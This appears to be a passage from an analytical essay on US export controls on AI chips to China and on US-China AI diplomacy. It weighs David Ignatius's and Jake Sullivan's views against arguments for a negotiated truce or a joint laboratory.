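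SMIC did this without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Older machines use light with a longer wavelength, which cannot print such fine patterns in one pass. The factory therefore splits each pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn, aligning each pass to within a few billionths of a metre. Each additional pass takes time and can introduce defects.

Defects do much more damage to AI chips than to phone chips, because AI chips are larger. In a simple model with randomly scattered defects, the yield is:

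share of working chips ≈ e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

If a factory averaged one defect for every four square centimetres, about 78 percent of its one-square-centimetre phone chips would work, compared with about 22 percent of its six-square-centimetre AI chips. A good Huawei phone therefore doesn't show that China can make AI chips cheaply or in large numbers.

The same caution applies to RealClearMarkets' *China Has Withstood the Export Restrictions That Hold the US Back* (2026), an opinion piece that calls the controls futile because SMIC has developed a 5-nanometre chip to rival Samsung's. TechInsights, the source of the finding, judged SMIC's new process substantially less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of Samsung and TSMC. SMIC has clearly advanced under the controls but remains years behind TSMC, which started mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020.

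The strongest sign that the controls hurt China is its shortage of AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had a policy to defend, and some outside analysts put Huawei's output several times higher. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no such motive, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

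### Leaks and Chinese substitutes

The shortage would have been worse without Nvidia's legal redesigns and a large black market. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range too wide to establish how much smuggling weakened the controls. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

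Huawei also obtained chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's most advanced chipmaker. Analysts found one in 2024 when they took apart a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had apparently ordered it, but denied any dealings with Huawei. CSIS later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million such chips, which means that some of the apparent progress in Chinese chip manufacturing was TSMC's work.

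The controls also pushed Chinese companies to replace American technology, although Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency in chips since at least 2015, when it announced its "Made in China 2025" plan. Before the controls, these companies had little reason to choose a weaker Huawei chip over Nvidia's, and afterwards many had no choice. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huang had a motive to stress the loss because he wanted to sell there again, but it did help his Chinese competitors, who gained revenue and customers willing to work through their chips' faults.

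Chinese engineers are also trying to replace the machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip. If they succeed, the controls will have given the United States some extra years but also created a permanent competitor to ASML. Those years will seem more worth that result to people who expect AI to start improving itself soon than to people who expect a long commercial contest.

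### Sullivan's defence and Trump's sales

Sullivan has continued to defend an active technology policy since leaving office. In his Foreign Affairs article *The Tech High Ground* (2026), he called technology the central front of the rivalry and wrote that Washington needed "a clear definition of success" and a consistent strategy.

A clear definition would make his own record easier to judge. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* sums up the "Sullivan doctrine" as staying several generations ahead in advanced technology. The United States and its partners roughly meet that test in chip manufacturing, where TSMC has reached 2 nanometres and SMIC is somewhere between 7 and 5, but the gap in AI models is only months. Sullivan's stated aim in September 2022, however, was the largest possible lead, and no result could show that Washington had achieved that.

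When President Trump agreed in December 2025 to sell China a much better Nvidia chip, Sullivan objected that China's main problem was a lack of advanced computing power and that Trump was solving it.

Trump had changed course more than once by then. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls. It let them resume that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20, apparently to protect domestic suppliers. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25 percent. The H200 scores about 15,800 under the formula in the October 2022 controls, more than three times the original limit of 4,800. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

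The policy was in political trouble by late 2026. Huang resigned on 12 November amid a scandal. His long effort to keep selling to China is the subject of the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026). On 25 November, Anne Applebaum, a journalist and severe critic of Trump, wrote in *What Happens to the Microchips Sold to China?* (2026) that Trump and his vice president had lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. She argued that Nvidia's growth had depended partly on favours from the administration, including exemptions from Biden's controls.

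Applebaum also warned that advanced chips might not stay in China. Ukrainian engineers had found Nvidia's Jetson Orin minicomputers, mounted on circuit boards stamped "Made in China", in a Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Nvidia replied that these were consumer products and that it did not sell them directly to Russia. They are far less powerful than the AI chips under dispute, so they are evidence of a trade route to Russia rather than a failure of the chip controls. Her more serious evidence is a report that some Chinese companies are already offering restricted chips to Russian customers.

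## How did he weigh racing China against cooperating with it?

Ignatius wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in technology and also wanted the two governments to talk about how their rivalry could go wrong. He seems to have seen no conflict between these aims. But his clearest argument for talks concerns ships and nuclear weapons, and the proposals for AI he reported came from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state.

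### The talks Beijing didn't want

In July 2022 China's ambassador, Qin Gang, told a security conference in Aspen that Beijing wanted "to reduce misunderstanding and miscalculation" with the United States. In *China Wants to “Reduce Misunderstanding” With the U.S.* (2022), Ignatius asked why, in that case, China kept resisting strategic stability talks, which are meant to lower the risk of rivals going to war by accident or miscalculation. Biden had first proposed the talks to Xi in November 2021. A senior official said the agenda would include a broader version of a 1998 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea, steps to prevent dangerous military activities, and a hotline, but did not mention AI.

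Ignatius thought Beijing was refusing partly because it would not admit that the relationship was competitive. Chinese diplomats talked of "win-win cooperation" and wanted Washington to return to the supportive policies that had helped China rise. He thought Beijing wanted the benefits of cooperation while still competing, since Xi openly planned to dominate major technologies. China may also have had a military reason, which the column doesn't discuss. Rules that make close encounters safer also make it easier for American ships and aircraft to keep operating near China, where Beijing doesn't want them.

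He named Taiwan as the main danger. The official he cited expected Xi to avoid an invasion and perhaps take "incremental steps", such as more flights through Taiwan's airspace or the seizure of a small island. Ignatius himself called the refusal to talk "lose-lose".

Within two weeks, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. China responded with large military exercises and cancelled several military contacts, including meetings under the 1998 agreement. This supports Ignatius's worry about poor communication, but it also exposes a weakness in his remedy, because if a government closes channels to show its anger, they will probably be closed during the crisis they were meant for.

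Ignatius was a little more hopeful after Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November. He wrote that the summit had at least set a "floor" under the relationship. He compared the two countries to "two cars careening down a narrow road, at ever higher speed" and added that the drivers were at least talking, but he didn't suggest that either should slow down.

### The forum at the cathedral

Two days after the Bali summit, Ignatius co-hosted Washington National Cathedral's annual forum in honour of his parents. The subject was AI and national security. According to The Georgetowner's *Man, Machine, and God* (2023), Eric Schmidt told the audience, "I want us to win." He put China ahead in communications, electronics, surveillance and new energy, and America "slightly ahead" in AI, quantum computing and biology. Two months earlier Schmidt had talked of reclaiming the technological lead, so he had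 either become more confident about AI or been thinking of other fields. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser to Biden, said the United States was also competing on its values, including privacy and civil liberties.

Kissinger, then 99, was more worried about the contest itself. He said that unless the leading powers found ways to limit AI, there would be "a mad race for some catastrophe", Ignatius reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. AI systems had already found chess moves that no human would consider, and Kissinger expected them to do the same in war. He also pointed out that a nuclear weapon cannot perceive a danger and start itself, or choose its own target.

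Kissinger wanted Biden to tell Xi that neither country could gain a one-sided advantage in this kind of warfare, and that they should begin by agreeing not to fight a high-tech war. Each country would then set up a small institution to warn its leaders about the dangers, and the two institutions would stay in touch. When Ignatius asked whether he was optimistic, Kissinger replied that he was, in the sense that failure would destroy everyone.

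The column makes the forum sound more united than it was. Ignatius wrote that Schmidt and Neuberger had "echoed" Kissinger's concerns, but he quoted neither of them and left out Schmidt's wish to win. Kissinger and Schmidt had written a book on AI together, and their views don't flatly contradict each other, since a country can build the best weapons in the hope of never using them. But someone who believes an advantage is impossible has much less reason to race for one.

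Ignatius did not say which of them was right. In his own voice, he called AI's power "world-changing" and noted that China had long refused nuclear arms control. US officials had told him China would not discuss limits until it had as many weapons as the United States and Russia. He gave Kissinger's proposal a whole column, which suggests some sympathy, but he neither urged Biden to adopt it nor said what Washington might offer in return. Neither his column nor the Georgetowner's report mentions the October 2022 controls, which were then less than six weeks old.

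### What he said in May 2024

The Washington AI Network transcript of Ignatius's remarks at SCSP's AI Expo on 7 May 2024 is mostly about Gaza, Ukraine, terrorism and his new novel about satellites, *Phantom Orbit*. He also said he had asked designers of the most advanced AI systems whether progress would stay as fast, and that they tended to answer "I don't know". "We better understand them before the models understand us," he said, concluding that the smartest people in business and government should study the technology together.

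This is a case for caution, but the cooperation he had in mind was between American companies and their own government. When the conversation turned to China, he talked about space. He said Chinese satellites could manoeuvre towards others and perhaps capture or disable them, and that one satellite observers had thought was dead had started moving again. He didn't mention chip controls, an AI race or talks with Beijing, although American and Chinese officials were due to hold their first AI talks a week later.

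Ignatius's most useful point for diplomacy was that private companies can control technology governments depend on. Ukraine's army relied on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites, and Ignatius imagined Musk tiring of the war, remembering that he wanted to sell cars in China, and switching the service off. Companies also control the leading AI models, so a president who makes promises to Beijing about AI has to be able to make those companies keep them.

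### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Kissinger kept pressing for negotiations until shortly before his death in November 2023. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, he and the political scientist Graham Allison called the United States and China the only two "AI superpowers" and urged Biden and Xi to discuss the subject at length in person. The presidents met near San Francisco on 15 November. The Strategist's *Summing up the Biden–Xi summit* (2023) reports that they agreed to restart military communications and to discuss the risks of AI.

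The discussion took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and produced no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. No second round is known to have followed while Biden was in office. Safety was hard to discuss separately from the chip controls when China regarded the controls as its main grievance.

Biden and Xi made a more definite commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, agreeing for the first time that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, this followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks. The agreement addressed one of Kissinger's fears, but it was an easy promise because neither government had shown any wish to give a machine that power. It also doesn't address the more likely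 problem of a president who has a few minutes to act on a warning from software.

When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, they focused mainly on trade and announced no new AI talks. AI came up again at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*, Esposito (2026) saw a shared interest in keeping non-state groups from releasing dangerous models, but wasn't sure that verifiable treaties would follow.

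In September Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes a Chinese account in which Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In July 2022, Beijing had held back while Washington talked about guardrails.

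Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November, the day before an Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen, that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

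This is close in form to what Ignatius wanted in 2022, which was a hotline and regular meetings between two countries that go on competing. Its value depends on whether each side takes the other's calls, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### "Compete like hell"

Jake Sullivan calls this combination managed competition. In a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said that the two countries should "compete like hell" but use enough diplomacy to prevent a war. He called competition a "chronic condition" that no grand bargain could end. He argued that the United States should try to stay ahead in AI while discussing shared risks with China, much as Washington and Moscow had negotiated over weapons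 while building them.

The Biden administration did not always balance competition with diplomacy. In a 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia found that its diplomacy with China "foundered" in the first two years, although it later restored important channels. They concluded that competition without this diplomacy would have been more dangerous. They relied heavily on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, who had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the study's criticism of the early years matches what Ignatius reported in July 2022.

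Ignatius's views are close to Sullivan's on most of this, and he used the administration's words "floor" and "guardrails" without irony. In his July column, he also criticised Beijing for not accepting "managed strategic competition", Kevin Rudd's phrase for much the same idea.

Ignatius and Sullivan differ more over whether the competition could cause a war. In February 2021, Ignatius feared that economic pressure could cause one. Sullivan's interviewer, Nathan Labenz, made a similar argument to him, comparing the chip controls to the oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor. Sullivan answered that the controls were much narrower, that he had seen no sign of China deciding on war because of them, and that people who make this comparison often also say the controls don't work.

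The first two points are strong, but the third is weaker because controls could hurt China badly for several years before they failed, and the risk of war would come in those years. Ignatius has not returned to his fear in any known column about the chip controls, so it's unclear whether Sullivan's answer would satisfy him.

Labenz also asked whether both countries would have to give up seeking strategic dominance. Sullivan admitted his answer would sound evasive and said some ambiguity was better for now than a declaration. That ambiguity is a weakness in managed competition, because China has little reason to trust talks about shared risks if it suspects that Washington wants a lead large enough to dictate terms. Ignatius's columns have the same weakness, since he never said how large a lead would be enough.

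### Should a close race be called off?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think a close race is a reason to stop racing. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead should run, but if both runners are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should cancel it.

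The reasoning is about expected value. Let p be a country's chance of winning, W the gain from winning and L the loss from losing, both measured against the present balance of power. Racing is better than a truce only if

p × W > (1 − p) × L

If losing would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, the United States should race only when its chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. As China catches up, that chance falls and the truce becomes more attractive.

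Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. If the lab stayed at the frontier, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, and neither would be tempted to attack before the other pulled ahead.

They also consider the objection that in AI a larger lead may bring ever larger rewards, especially once AI speeds up AI research. They reply that this gives the leader a reason to race, but that two evenly matched competitors gain little from each early step, and each can match the other's spending. This reply is only partly convincing, because a government that looks ahead will value an early step for the later ones it makes possible, and it may not trust its rival to keep pace without ever pulling ahead.

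The harder problem is that the formula assumes both sides would keep a truce. A country that stops while its rival continues in secret loses. Goldstein and Salib point to the inspections under New START, a US-Russian nuclear treaty, and argue that the best AI systems need industrial sites too big to hide. Labenz thought AI would be much harder to check, because satellites can see missile silos but not what happens inside a data centre. Inspectors could probably find the buildings, but they couldn't tell whether the computers inside were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions without access to the machines.

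The current US lead over China also falls between the two footraces. Goldstein and Salib themselves doubted that DeepSeek had brought China level, and Epoch AI later estimated that China trails by an average of seven months, which is neither a tie nor a commanding lead.

Ignatius shares the concern that a race could end in disaster, or at least he gave Kissinger a good deal of room to express it. But in his 2018 "Sputnik moment" column and his 2022 column on losing the AI race, he and his sources treated Chinese progress as a reason for America to organise itself and try harder. The alliance of techno-democracies he praised would have excluded China.

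Ignatius does not consider a truce or a joint laboratory in any of his known columns. He uses the Cold War as a precedent, as Goldstein and Salib do, but he wanted hotlines and rules for encounters at sea, which leave each country free to build what it likes. New START, by contrast, limited how many weapons each side could deploy and let the other side's inspectors count them.
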